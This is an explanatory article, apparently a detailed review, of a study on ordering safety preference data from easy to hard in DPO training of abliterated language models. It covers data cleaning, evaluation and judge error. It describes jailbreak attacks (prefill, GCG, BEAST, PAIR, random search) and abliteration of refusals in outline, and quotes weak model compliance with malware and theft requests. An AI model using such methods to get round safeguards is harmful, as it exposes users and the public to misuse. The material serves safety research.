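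The number of appearances overstates the influence of easy pairs. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the chosen response from the rejected one, so the tenth appearance usually has less effect than the first. However, the smaller weight on easy pairs doesn't make up for hard pairs that the schedule never shows.

### Stages and a moving reference

Curri-DPO divides the sorted data into three equal buckets and trains on them one after another. It shuffles the pairs within each bucket. Each pair appears five times, all during its bucket's stage, so the schedule changes the order of the data but not how often each pair appears.

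It also changes the reference model. If $\pi^{(k)}$ is the model at the end of stage $k$, then the reference for the next stage is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(k+1)} = \pi^{(k)}$$

Kumar and colleagues say the purpose is to focus each stage on its own bucket rather than have the model relearn what it already learned.

Replacing the reference changes the loss but not the model's parameters. When the current model becomes the reference, the log-ratio gap $g$ returns to 0 for every pair in the dataset and every gradient weight returns to 0.5, as at the start of training.

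If what the model learns in the first stage opens a gap of 20 for a pair in the second bucket, that pair's weight would be 0.12 with $\beta = 0.1$ and the original reference. Resetting the reference raises the weight to 0.5, about four times as large and the same as for a pair the model has learned nothing about. If the first stage instead moved the model towards the unsafe response and the gap is −10, the reset lowers the weight from 0.73 to 0.5. The reset therefore removes DPO's usual emphasis on the pairs that lag behind, at least until new gaps open.

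It also lets the model move further from its starting point. Under the drift penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF, the best model for a reward $r$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Imagine that each of three stages learned the same reward and trained until it reached this optimum. Each stage would multiply the previous model by the same factor, giving

$$\pi^{(3)}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{(0)}(y \mid x)\,e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$$

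where $\pi^{(0)}$ is the untrained model. A single stage with $\beta$ cut to a third, from 0.1 to about 0.033, would have the same optimum. Three stages would therefore amount to a much weaker penalty on drift.

In practice, stages use different pairs and stop before the optimum, which a second calculation can allow for. Suppose the gap for a typical pair grows at each step in proportion to its gradient weight, through training on that pair or on similar ones. If the rate is set so that a full run with a fixed reference ends at a gap of 40, the first third of the run takes the gap to about 28.5, because most of the movement happens early, while the weight is still large. If the reference is reset after each third, the gap grows by that amount three times and ends at about 86 relative to the original model, more than twice as far in the same number of steps.

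The calculation assumes that all the stages push the model in the same direction, and it ignores that many optimisers partly compensate for small gradients. The true difference could be considerably smaller, but its sign should stay the same as long as the stages teach broadly the same thing.

Kumar and colleagues' training curves fit this account. They tracked how much more probable the model made the safe response than the unsafe one on held-out pairs, and under Staged-Competence this margin jumped at each stage boundary. They left the reference model out of the measurement, so the jumps reflect real changes in the model being trained. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to the fresh gradient signal from each new level of difficulty, but a reset would also strengthen the gradient, even if the new pairs were no harder.

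Quality can fall as the model drifts further from its starting point, and nothing in the second or third stage directly measures that drift. When the Yi model trained for five epochs per stage under Staged-Competence, its quality declined slightly, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to over-optimising the preferences. They cut its training to four epochs per stage, about a fifth fewer steps than under the other schedules.

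### Staged-Competence, step by step

Curri-DPO makes no use of the ranking within a bucket. Kumar and colleagues filled this gap by running competence-based sampling inside each stage. For the Llama model, the procedure is:

1. Compute every pair's preference alignment margin with the untrained model, and sort the pairs from highest to lowest.
2. Cut the list into three buckets of 2,457 pairs.
3. Use the untrained model as both the starting point and the reference.
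4. Rank the pairs in the first bucket from 0 to 1.
5. At each step, compute $c(t)$, draw 32 pairs from those ranked at or below it, and make one DPO update.
6. After five epochs' worth of steps, make the current model the new reference.
7. Move to the next bucket, start $c(t)$ again from its initial value, and repeat steps 4 to 6. Stop after the third bucket.

A stage has about 384 steps, since $5 \times 2{,}457 / 32 \approx 384$. The pool develops as follows:

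| Step | Competence $c(t)$ | Pairs in the pool | Chance that a given pair in the pool enters the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 128 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 398 | 8% |
| 96 | 0.50 | 1,229 | 2.6% |
| 192 | 0.71 | 1,737 | 1.8% |
| 288 | 0.87 | 2,127 | 1.5% |
| 384 | 1.00 | 2,457 | 1.3% |

The opening phase is brief. The square root rises so steeply at the start that the pool holds 5% of the bucket at the first step, even though $c_0$ is 1%. The easiest pairs make most of their extra appearances during the next few dozen steps.

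The exposure formula now applies within each bucket instead of across the whole dataset. This produces a sawtooth pattern. In the table below, 0 is the easiest pair in the full ranking and 1 the hardest:

| Place in the full ranking | Standard DPO, Sequential and Curri-DPO | Sqrt-Competence | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.32 | 5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
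| 0.50 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.68 | 5 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A pair at 0.32 and a pair at 0.35 have nearly the same difficulty, but the model sees one more than 20 times as often as the other, only because a bucket boundary falls between them. This difference is a by-product of restarting the pool in each stage and has no basis in any theory of learning from easy to hard.

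More usefully, the restart also increases training on hard pairs. Under Sqrt-Competence, the hardest third of the data accounts for only 11% of the draws, so each of its pairs appears 1.7 times on average. Staged-Competence gives each third its own 384 steps, which raises that average to five. The very hardest pairs remain rare, but hard pairs as a group get as much training as in standard DPO.

The two schedules also end at different levels of difficulty. The average pair in a Sqrt-Competence batch starts near the easy end of the ranking and rises towards the middle, where a random batch would be, so the model never trains on batches harder than random ones. Staged-Competence ends with batches drawn only from the hardest third. The average pair's place in the ranking rises from near 0 to 0.17 in the first stage, from about 0.34 to 0.5 in the second, and from about 0.68 to 0.83 in the third.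 About 42% of the overall increase in difficulty comes in two sudden jumps between stages, and the rest happens within them. Platanios and colleagues used a continuous schedule to avoid such jumps, noting that an earlier translation curriculum with five difficulty levels was highly sensitive to settings such as the length of each phase.

The ranking never changes during training. It reflects how difficult each pair was for the untrained model, but by the third stage the model has had 768 steps of safety tuning, and some pairs in the last bucket may have become easy. Platanios and colleagues' framework allows difficulty to depend on the learner's current state, so one could rescore the remaining pairs between stages. This would require one new response per prompt and might make better use of the last bucket.

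Kumar and colleagues also had to choose the number of stages. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 7 with a single random seed on a validation set, and picked 3 as the most stable across the three models. With one stage, the method is the same as Sqrt-Competence. Each additional stage resets the reference model once more and narrows the buckets, so the number of stages affects how far the model can move as well as how finely the schedule divides the data.

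## How was easy-to-hard ordering tested on safety data?

Kumar and colleagues trained three language models with each of the five schedules and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 45 training runs. They then tested the models on harmful prompts from other sources and under jailbreak attacks.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, bases each main result on a single training run and uses only two attacks. The revision repeats the main runs with three random seeds and adds three attacks.

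The first version appeared at GlobalSouthML, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop promotes machine learning research in developing economies, and ICML lists it as an affinity event on 9 July 2026. It asked for papers of up to four pages, which reviewers judged without knowing who wrote them. The workshop is non-archival, so the same work can still be published elsewhere. Its reviewers assessed the first version, so their review did not cover the repeated runs or the newer attacks.

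### Cleaning the preference data

The training pairs come from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In both, the "chosen" response is the one annotators preferred, often for reasons that have little to do with safety. Kumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini label each response as safe or unsafe, and kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This reduced the data from 92,840 pairs to 10,931, and they call the resulting dataset PiKacHHU.

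| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before cleaning | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety label marks the safer of two responses, but the safer one may still be harmful. In one example, the prompt is about how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen response suggests where to put the plate, while the rejected response offers no help.

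In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is the less helpful one, which may be a good refusal. The pair about a senator's home address comes from this dataset.

Both of these examples are reversed pairs, in which the labels favour the less safe response. Such pairs seem to be rare, however. If the safety labels alone decided which pairs to keep, reversed pairs make up only 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF and, by the same calculation, 1.8% of HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 17.8% of pairs have a safe chosen response, but only 16.0% survived the cleaning, so the remaining 1.8% must have two safe responses. Since 2.1% of rejected responses are safe, that leaves 0.3% of pairs with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one.

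| Chosen / rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / safe (reversed) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The main problem with PKU-SafeRLHF is that most pairs compare two harmful answers, so training on them would teach a model to prefer the milder answer rather than to refuse. Most pairs in HH-RLHF compare two safe responses, so they teach little about the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour.

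All five methods train on the cleaned pairs, so the cleaning can't explain any difference between them. But it means the main results come from a small, unusually clean dataset, about 64% of which is from PKU-SafeRLHF.

GPT-4o-mini also grades the trained models' answers. If it mislabels a type of harmful answer as safe, that type can enter the training data as a chosen response and go undetected in the tests. All methods use the same training pairs and judge, so this should distort the comparison between methods less than it distorts the absolute rates.

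Kumar and colleagues set aside 1,093 pairs for validation and 2,185 for testing, the same ones for all three models. They also removed any training pair whose prompt appears in either set. This left between 7,371 and 7,390 training pairs, depending on the model.

### Models without built-in refusals

The three starting models are abliterated versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The original models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so a better training schedule would show little advantage. Kumar and colleagues chose abliterated models so that safety would come entirely from DPO.

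An abliterated model may not provide a completely fresh start. Abliteration usually edits a model's weights to disable an internal signal that triggers refusals, but it doesn't erase everything the model learned about which requests are harmful. DPO may then be partly restoring refusals, which could be easier than teaching them to a model that never refused anything. The experiments therefore don't show how the schedules would work on a base model with no earlier safety training.

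According to *JOSIEFIED Model Family*, Goekdeniz-Guelmez also fine-tuned the Qwen model after abliteration to make it as uncensored as possible. This could make refusal harder to restore, so differences between the Qwen results and the other two may not come from the architecture.

### Training with LoRA

Kumar and colleagues did not update all of each model's parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

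$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, the correction is $2BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but $A$ and $B$ together hold only 131,072.

They applied LoRA to the query and value projections, two sets of matrices in the model's attention layers. The query projections help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value projections determine what information it takes from them. For the Llama model, LoRA trains about 6.8 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the total. Because only this set of corrections, called the adapter, is trained, a single 48 GB graphics card is enough. The main experiments took 450 to 600 GPU-hours including evaluation, or roughly 10 to 13 hours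 per run.

LoRA restricts how a model can change, which could affect how well the schedule works. For example, a small adapter may have less room to learn the hard pairs without disturbing what it learned from the easy ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the advantage of Staged-Competence persists when training updates all the weights.

### What the comparison holds constant

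The experiments compare Staged-Competence with standard DPO, the baseline, and with three other curricula that have only some of its components: Sequential, Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO. All five methods use the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. They also make nearly the same number of updates for each model, so a method can't do better just by training for longer.

Kumar and colleagues used the same settings for every method, which prevented them from tuning their own more carefully than the others. But those settings may not be the best ones for each method. Standard DPO might produce safer models with a different learning rate or a smaller $\beta$, and the methods could rank differently if each used its best settings.

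One of the two departures from this uniform treatment is the number of stages, which only the staged methods have. Kumar and colleagues chose three using only the validation pairs, and they state that no test result influenced the decision. However, the first version already used three stages, when the data had only a training part and a test part. The validation experiment may therefore have confirmed an existing choice.

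The other exception is Yi-1.5-9B, which trains for only four epochs per stage under Staged-Competence because its quality declined at five. If the shorter training affects the safety comparison, it probably puts Staged-Competence at a disadvantage. But it favours Staged-Competence in the comparison of general abilities, because Kumar and colleagues adjusted only that method in response to the decline in quality.

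The three seeds change the adapter's initial values and the random part of the data order. The spread between runs therefore indicates how much a result depends on chance in training, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

### Harmful prompts

Three benchmarks supply harmful prompts with no attack attached:

- **AdvBench** consists of blunt instructions, such as a request to write a script that spreads malware.
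- **SorryBench** spreads its prompts evenly over a detailed list of topics. Some are less clear-cut than others, such as giving advice that should come from a qualified professional.
- **HEx-PHI** covers categories of harm that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta prohibit.

Each of the three test sets has several hundred prompts, so a single answer changes the harmful response rate by less than a percentage point. None of them supplied training pairs, and Kumar and colleagues treat all three as out-of-distribution.

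They also checked how often each model favours the safe response in the held-out PiKacHHU pairs. They tested general abilities with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

### Jailbreak attacks

| Attack | General idea | Harmful requests | Adapted to each trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Supplies the opening of a harmful answer | 400 | No |
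| GCG | Adds an optimised string of odd-looking text | 398 | No |
| BEAST | Adds text found by a fast automated search | 40 | Yes |
| PAIR | Uses another language model to reword the request | 40 | Yes |
| Adaptive random search | Adds text found by trial and error | 40 | Yes |

The prefill test uses the dataset that Zhao and colleagues built for their work on dual-objective training. The requests for the other four attacks come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviours for testing attacks and defences.

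The last column matters because an attack that works on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety. Kumar and colleagues prepared the GCG strings on the original releases and then applied them to every trained model. A model that changed more in training could resist these strings simply because they no longer fit it, while an attacker with access to the model could prepare new ones. The first version was open to this objection. In the revision, BEAST, PAIR and adaptive random search attack the trained model directly, so they better test whether a defence holds against an attacker who adapts to it.

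Kumar and colleagues ran the adaptive random search only once per request, and they describe the resulting success rates as a lower bound on what a more determined attacker would achieve.

A smaller problem is that the PAIR results for Qwen may not be comparable with those for Llama and Yi. Kumar and colleagues say the attacker, the language model that rewords the requests, comes from a different family than the targets. That is true for Llama and Yi, but the attacker appears to be the same abliterated Qwen model from which they trained the Qwen targets. An attacker may be better at finding wordings that work on a closely related model.

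The three adaptive attacks also have small samples of 40 requests, so one request changes the measured success rate in a single run by 2.5 percentage points. If an attack's true success rate is 40%, the choice of requests alone produces a standard error of about 7.7 points with 40 requests, compared with 2.4 points with 400. Repeating the training with other seeds does little to reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same 40 requests. The error partly cancels when comparing two methods on the same requests, but small differences under these attacks are still weak evidence that one method is better.

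The small samples also affect the headline jailbreak result, which averages all five attacks. If each attack counts equally, the three with 40 requests make up 60% of the average.

Kumar and colleagues report results on these three attacks only for standard DPO and Staged-Competence. They tested the other curricula against prefill and GCG. They therefore provide no evidence on how Sequential training, which changes only the order of the pairs, performs against an attack adapted to the trained model.

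### How different are the test prompts?

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish benchmark prompts from training prompts using their embeddings, because if the two sets were very similar, good benchmark results would be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar requests. They measured the classifier's success by AUC, the probability that it gives a random benchmark prompt a higher "benchmark" score than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

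| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| One half of the training prompts with the other half | 0.503 |
| Training prompts with HEx-PHI | 0.964 |
| Training prompts with SorryBench | 0.978 |
| Training prompts with AdvBench | 0.998 |

These figures come from the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The smaller encoder that Kumar and colleagues used for the difficulty scores gave similar results. The classifier scored near chance when separating the two halves of the training data, which confirms that it doesn't find differences where there are none.

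The test prompts are clearly distinguishable from the training prompts, but a classifier can tell them apart by wording alone. The licence plate prompt is a question that a person might type, while AdvBench prompts are formal commands, so a classifier could separate the two even if the requests were exactly the same. A high AUC is therefore good evidence that the phrasing is unfamiliar, but weaker evidence that the kinds of harm are.

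Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the prompts into categories of harm, which provides more direct evidence about content. Some of the largest differences are:

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% |
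| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% |

Categories that each account for less than 5% of the training prompts make up 38.6% of the benchmark prompts, so many test requests are of types that were rare in training. But every benchmark category appears in the training data, and the largest, illegal activity, has almost the same share in both (26.1% in training and 24.8% in testing). The two sets overlap by about 75%, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each category. The benchmarks therefore mostly test whether the models still refuse when familiar harms appear in new wording and a different mix.

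## How far did harmful responses and jailbreaks fall, and at what cost?

In the November version of their study, Kumar and colleagues report that, compared with standard DPO, Staged-Competence cut the harmful response rate from 23.5% to 9.9% and the attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%. Both rates are averages over three models and three training seeds.

| Version and measure | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Fall in points | Relative fall |
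|---|---|---|---|---|
| November, harmful responses (three seeds) | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 | 58% |
| November, five attacks (three seeds) | 37.4% | 20.9% | 16.5 | 44% |
| May, harmful responses (one run) | 21.8% | 5.7% | 16.1 | 74% |
| May, two attacks (one run) | 31.2% | 11.3% | 19.9 | 64% |

These are large improvements from changing only the training schedule, but the resulting models are still far from safe. They answer about one in ten plainly worded harmful prompts, and about one in five jailbreak attempts succeeds. The average over five attacks also understates the risk from an attacker who tries several and uses whichever works best on a given model.

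### From May to November

In the abstract on ICML's website, Kumar and colleagues give the May results as reductions of 16% and 20%, but these are percentage points. The harmful response rate fell from 21.8% to 5.7%. A relative fall of 16% would have taken it only to 18.3%, so the wording makes the May result look much weaker than it was.

The improvements are smaller in the November version, especially in relative terms. For harmful responses, this is mostly because Staged-Competence's rate rose from 5.7% in May to 9.9% in November, while standard DPO's rose only from 21.8% to 23.5%. The May run may have been lucky, but the training set also shrank by about 16%, from 8,744 pairs to roughly 7,400, because the November version set some pairs aside for validation.

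That could matter for the Qwen model. In the May experiments, training it on 75% of the data raised its average harmful response rate under Staged-Competence from 4.0% to 16.1%. The same reduction barely changed the Llama model's rate, which went from 11.4% to 10.3%.

The attack results differ for another reason, since the November average adds the three attacks that adapt to the trained model. Some of the May improvement may have come from GCG strings that no longer fitted the models after training, which would help explain the smaller relative fall in November. The seeds and the training set also changed, so the smaller fall doesn't prove this. The November figures are the better estimate of the effect on both measures.

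### One model accounts for most of the average

In November, the harmful response rate fell by 24.8 points for Qwen3-8B, but by only 8.2 and 7.7 points for the other two models. Qwen3-8B accounts for about 61% of the total improvement. Without it, the average fall would be 8.0 points instead of 13.6.

All three models improved, but three are too few to estimate reliably how much a fourth would improve. If they were a random sample of models, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall would run from about −11 to 38 points. The median fall, 8.2 points, is probably a better guess for a new model than the mean.

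The single runs from May help to explain why Qwen stands out. Each cell gives the rate under standard DPO, followed by the rate under Staged-Competence:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 18.7% → 5.4% | 38.5% → 0.4% | 1.5% → 0.2% |
| SorryBench | 28.0% → 18.7% | 29.6% → 8.9% | 16.2% → 4.2% |
| HEx-PHI | 24.0% → 10.0% | 30.7% → 2.7% | 8.7% → 0.7% |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 23.6% → 11.4% | 32.9% → 4.0% | 8.8% → 1.7% |
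| Prefill attack | 46.5% → 24.2% | 51.7% → 16.2% | 26.5% → 9.2% |
| GCG attack | 23.6% → 8.3% | 26.9% → 8.3% | 11.8% → 1.5% |

After standard DPO, Qwen still answered more than a third of the AdvBench prompts, although these are the bluntest requests in the three benchmarks. Yi answered only 1.5% of them after the same training. Qwen's improvement is therefore large in large part because standard DPO worked so badly on it. The shared training settings may not have suited Qwen. A developer who saw this result would probably try other settings before adopting a new method, and that might close part of the gap.

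In May, Yi's average fell by the fewest points, but its relative fall was larger than Llama's (81% against 52%). Standard DPO had already brought Yi's average down to 8.8%, so it could fall by at most another 8.8 points.

SorryBench has the highest remaining rate for every model, but some of its requests are borderline, so part of that rate may depend on how strict the judge is.

The prefill results help show whether safety tuning is shallow, because this attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and so bypasses an opening refusal. Staged-Competence cut the attack's success rate by 17 to 36 points, so it must have changed more than the model's first words. However, the attack still succeeded in 9% to 24% of cases.

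These success rates may be somewhat too high for both methods. The judge scores the supplied opening together with the model's continuation, so it could label a response harmful because of the opening alone, even if the model then refuses.

The two methods differ much less on held-out preference pairs. In May, the share of pairs in which the model gave the safe response the higher probability rose from 89.8% to 91.3% for Llama, from 86.7% to 89.6% for Qwen and from 85.5% to 88.2% for Yi. A developer who checked only these pairs would have seen little sign that one Qwen model answered a third of harmful prompts and the other answered 4%.

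The mismatch has two likely causes. Like the DPO loss, this measure compares only the two responses in each pair, not others the model might write. It also adds up log-probabilities over all tokens, which tends to favour the shorter response. A model can therefore rank a brief refusal above a long set of unsafe instructions and still comply when asked.

### Rare types of harm

Kumar and colleagues also report larger gains on rare categories of harm, each making up less than 5% of the training prompts. This would be good evidence of generalisation, because a model that only memorised which topics to refuse should improve most on the common ones.

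But the relative falls are nearly the same, at 73% in rare categories and 75% in common ones, and an equal relative fall is larger in points when the starting rate is higher. The larger gain in points on rare categories therefore seems to be mainly because standard DPO did worse there, rather than because Staged-Competence is especially effective on them.

Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses by about the same proportion on types of harm that are rare in the training data as on those that are common.

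The category results also seem to come from the May run. Combining the categories gives an overall harmful response rate of about 21.6% for standard DPO and 5.6% for Staged-Competence. The May averages are 21.8% and 5.7%, while the three-seed averages are 23.5% and 9.9%. Combining categories gives every prompt equal weight, while the averages give every benchmark equal weight. This can explain the small differences from the May averages, but the gap between 5.6% and 9.9% is too large to explain this way.

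If so, the category analysis uses a single run, and that run was more favourable to Staged-Competence than the later average. With more seeds, the falls in rare and common categories may well remain similar, but three-quarters is probably an overestimate for both.

### Costs in general ability and over-refusal

In November, Staged-Competence scored between 0.9 and 3.0 points lower than standard DPO on MMLU, the exam-style test. Results on HellaSwag were mixed, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. The single runs from May give a more detailed picture, including the models before DPO:

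| Test and model | Before DPO | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, Llama | 56.0% | 53.9% | 52.6% |
| MMLU accuracy, Qwen | 70.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| MMLU accuracy, Yi | 66.0% | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| HellaSwag accuracy, Llama | 44.8% | 42.4% | 41.3% |
| HellaSwag accuracy, Qwen | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| HellaSwag accuracy, Yi | 58.5% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| XSTest over-refusal, Llama | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
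| XSTest over-refusal, Qwen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XSTest over-refusal, Yi | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Safety tuning reduced MMLU accuracy under both methods, and Staged-Competence reduced it more than standard DPO did in all three models. Yi lost 2.5 points under standard DPO and 6.6 points under Staged-Competence, even though Kumar and colleagues had shortened its training to protect quality.

They summarised the May results by averaging MMLU and HellaSwag, which hides much of this loss. Compared with standard DPO, Yi lost 4.1 points on MMLU but gained 2.7 on HellaSwag, so its average fell by only 0.7 points. The two tests measure different skills, so getting better at choosing the sensible ending to a short passage doesn't make up for answering fewer factual questions correctly.

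A drop of one to three points is small relative to the safety improvement, at least on these tests, but it complicates the comparison between methods. Staged-Competence may be safer partly because it gives up more general ability, and standard DPO could make the same trade-off with longer training or a smaller $\beta$. A fairer comparison would tune both methods to the same MMLU score and then compare their harmful response rates. Both tests are also multiple-choice, so they can't detect whether a model's written answers have become vaguer or less useful.

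The over-refusal result is more reassuring. Nearly all the training prompts are harmful and every chosen response is safe, so a model could have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Yi refused nine of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest (3.6%), compared with three under standard DPO. However, XSTest's questions are short and clearly harmless when read properly. Questions from a nurse about lethal doses, or from a security engineer about how an exploit works, would be a harder test.

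### How many harmful answers did the judge miss?

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels on 93% of the 200 responses that Kumar and colleagues checked. Because 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it missed, they conclude that their reported gains are conservative.

Whether this follows depends on how the judge's errors are distributed between the two methods. The sample was balanced by the judge's own verdict, with 100 responses it called harmful and 100 it called safe:

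| | Judge said harmful | Judge said safe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans said harmful | 99 | 13 |
| Humans said safe | 1 | 87 |

One can work out the true rates from a formula long used for imperfect medical tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models. Let $\theta$ be the true harmful response rate and $p$ the rate according to the judge. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and specificity, $c$, is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. Then

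$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If $s$ and $c$ are the same for both methods, the true gap between them is the measured gap divided by $s + c - 1$. That divisor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so under this assumption the true gap is larger than the measured one and the gains are conservative.

The judge's sensitivity calculated directly from the table, $99/112$ or 88%, is too high because harmful verdicts make up half of the sample but a much smaller share of the actual results. Suppose the sample came from a pool with equal numbers of responses from the two methods, and the judge called about 17% of that pool harmful. In 1,000 such responses, it would correctly identify about 165 harmful ones and miss about 108, giving a sensitivity of only 60%.

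Alternatively, suppose that the same share of the judge's verdicts is wrong for each method, so that 13% of "safe" verdicts and 1% of "harmful" verdicts are mistaken. The true rate is then $0.99p + 0.13(1-p)$. This adds more to the rate for Staged-Competence, because it has more "safe" verdicts to correct:

| Assumption about the judge | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
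| No mistakes | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 |
| Catches 88% of harmful responses from each method | 25.6% | 10.0% | 15.6 |
| Catches 60% of harmful responses from each method | 38.7% | 16.1% | 22.6 |
| 13% of "safe" verdicts are wrong for each method | 33.2% | 21.5% | 11.7 |

On the last assumption, the gap shrinks to about 12 points and the relative reduction drops from 58% to 35%, so the reported gains would be overstated rather than conservative. Under every correction, the true harmful response rates are higher than the reported ones, possibly by a lot. The error rate is also uncertain, since 13 errors in 100 verdicts are compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 21%.

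The last assumption is probably too pessimistic about Staged-Competence. In May, the Qwen model trained this way gave harmful answers to 0.4% of AdvBench prompts, according to the judge. If nearly all its other answers were plain refusals, it is unlikely that 13% of them were harmful. The judge is more likely to make mistakes on partial or evasive answers, which may be more common under standard DPO.

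But there is also a reason to expect more mistakes under Staged-Competence. GPT-4o-mini also selected the training data, so some chosen responses may be harmful ones that it mistook for safe. If Staged-Competence moves the model further towards the chosen responses than standard DPO does, it could teach the model to produce more such harmful responses.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that we shouldn't assume a judge has the same error rates for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $s + c - 1$ for judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, barely better than chance. Applying one error rate to both models can then give a confident result in the wrong direction.

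Those two models differ more than two versions of the same model trained on the same pairs, and grading biology answers is a different task from recognising harmful ones. If 13% of the judge's "safe" verdicts were wrong under standard DPO, about 26% would have to be wrong under Staged-Competence for the improvement in harmful responses to disappear completely. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the judge check doesn't establish that its reported size is conservative. That would require reporting the judge's errors separately for each method, ideally with a larger sample.

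### What counts as a harmful response?

Two examples from the May version show how wide a range of responses can be judged "harmful". Asked for a script to spread malware, the Llama model trained with standard DPO wrote a few lines of Python that list the files in a folder and define a way to delete one, but nothing that spreads to another computer. Asked how to steal a company's confidential information and sell it, the model mostly suggested legal research, such as reading analyst reports and attending conferences, before advising the user to find employees willing to share information. The model trained with Staged-Competence refused both requests.

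Kumar and colleagues present both answers from the standard model as policy violations. That is reasonable, since the model accepted a harmful request both times and the second answer ends with improper advice. But neither answer would help a criminal much. A yes-or-no verdict counts them the same as working malware, so the harmful response rate is a better measure of how often a model goes along with harmful requests than of how much danger results.

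The choice of judge can matter even more for jailbreaks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight methods of scoring 1,040 responses by two Llama models to GCG attacks. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.6%. All eight methods agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that people had labelled successful.

The classifiers also made different kinds of errors. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed only 3 successful attacks but wrongly counted 20 other responses as successful. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 and wrongly counted 6. A language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict using written criteria agreed best with people. This is somewhat reassuring about Kumar and colleagues' judge, which also gives a two-way verdict, although a judge that agrees well with people in one setting may not do so in another.

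The human check covered only responses to the three safety benchmarks, not jailbreak responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often did little better than chance on attacked models' responses in a test set balanced between harmful and harmless cases. Judges that were accurate on ordinary responses were not reliably accurate on these. How much accuracy fell depended on the combination of attack and model, so the same judge could make different errors for standard DPO and Staged-Competence under the same attack.

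The 93% agreement is therefore much stronger evidence for the fall in harmful responses to ordinary prompts than for the fall in attack success. The measured gap in attack success is large, at 16.5 points, and the judge's errors would have to differ substantially between the two methods to produce all of it. Human labels on even a few hundred responses, split across the two methods and the five attacks, would make it much clearer how far to trust that gap.

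## Is the easy-to-hard order what produces the gain?

Besides ordering the pairs from easy to hard, Staged-Competence shows some pairs much more often than others, starts each stage with a small pool, and resets the reference model twice. Any of these changes could make a model safer. Kumar and colleagues tested three simpler schedules that have only some of these features, and the results give a rough idea of what each feature contributes.

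### How the simpler schedules did

The table shows how far the harmful response rate fell compared with standard DPO, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three benchmarks:

| Schedule | What it changes | May (one run) | November (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Order | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Order, growing pool | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Curri-DPO | Order of stages, reference resets | 6.9 | 4.5 |
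| Staged-Competence | Order, growing pool, reference resets | 16.1 | 13.6 |

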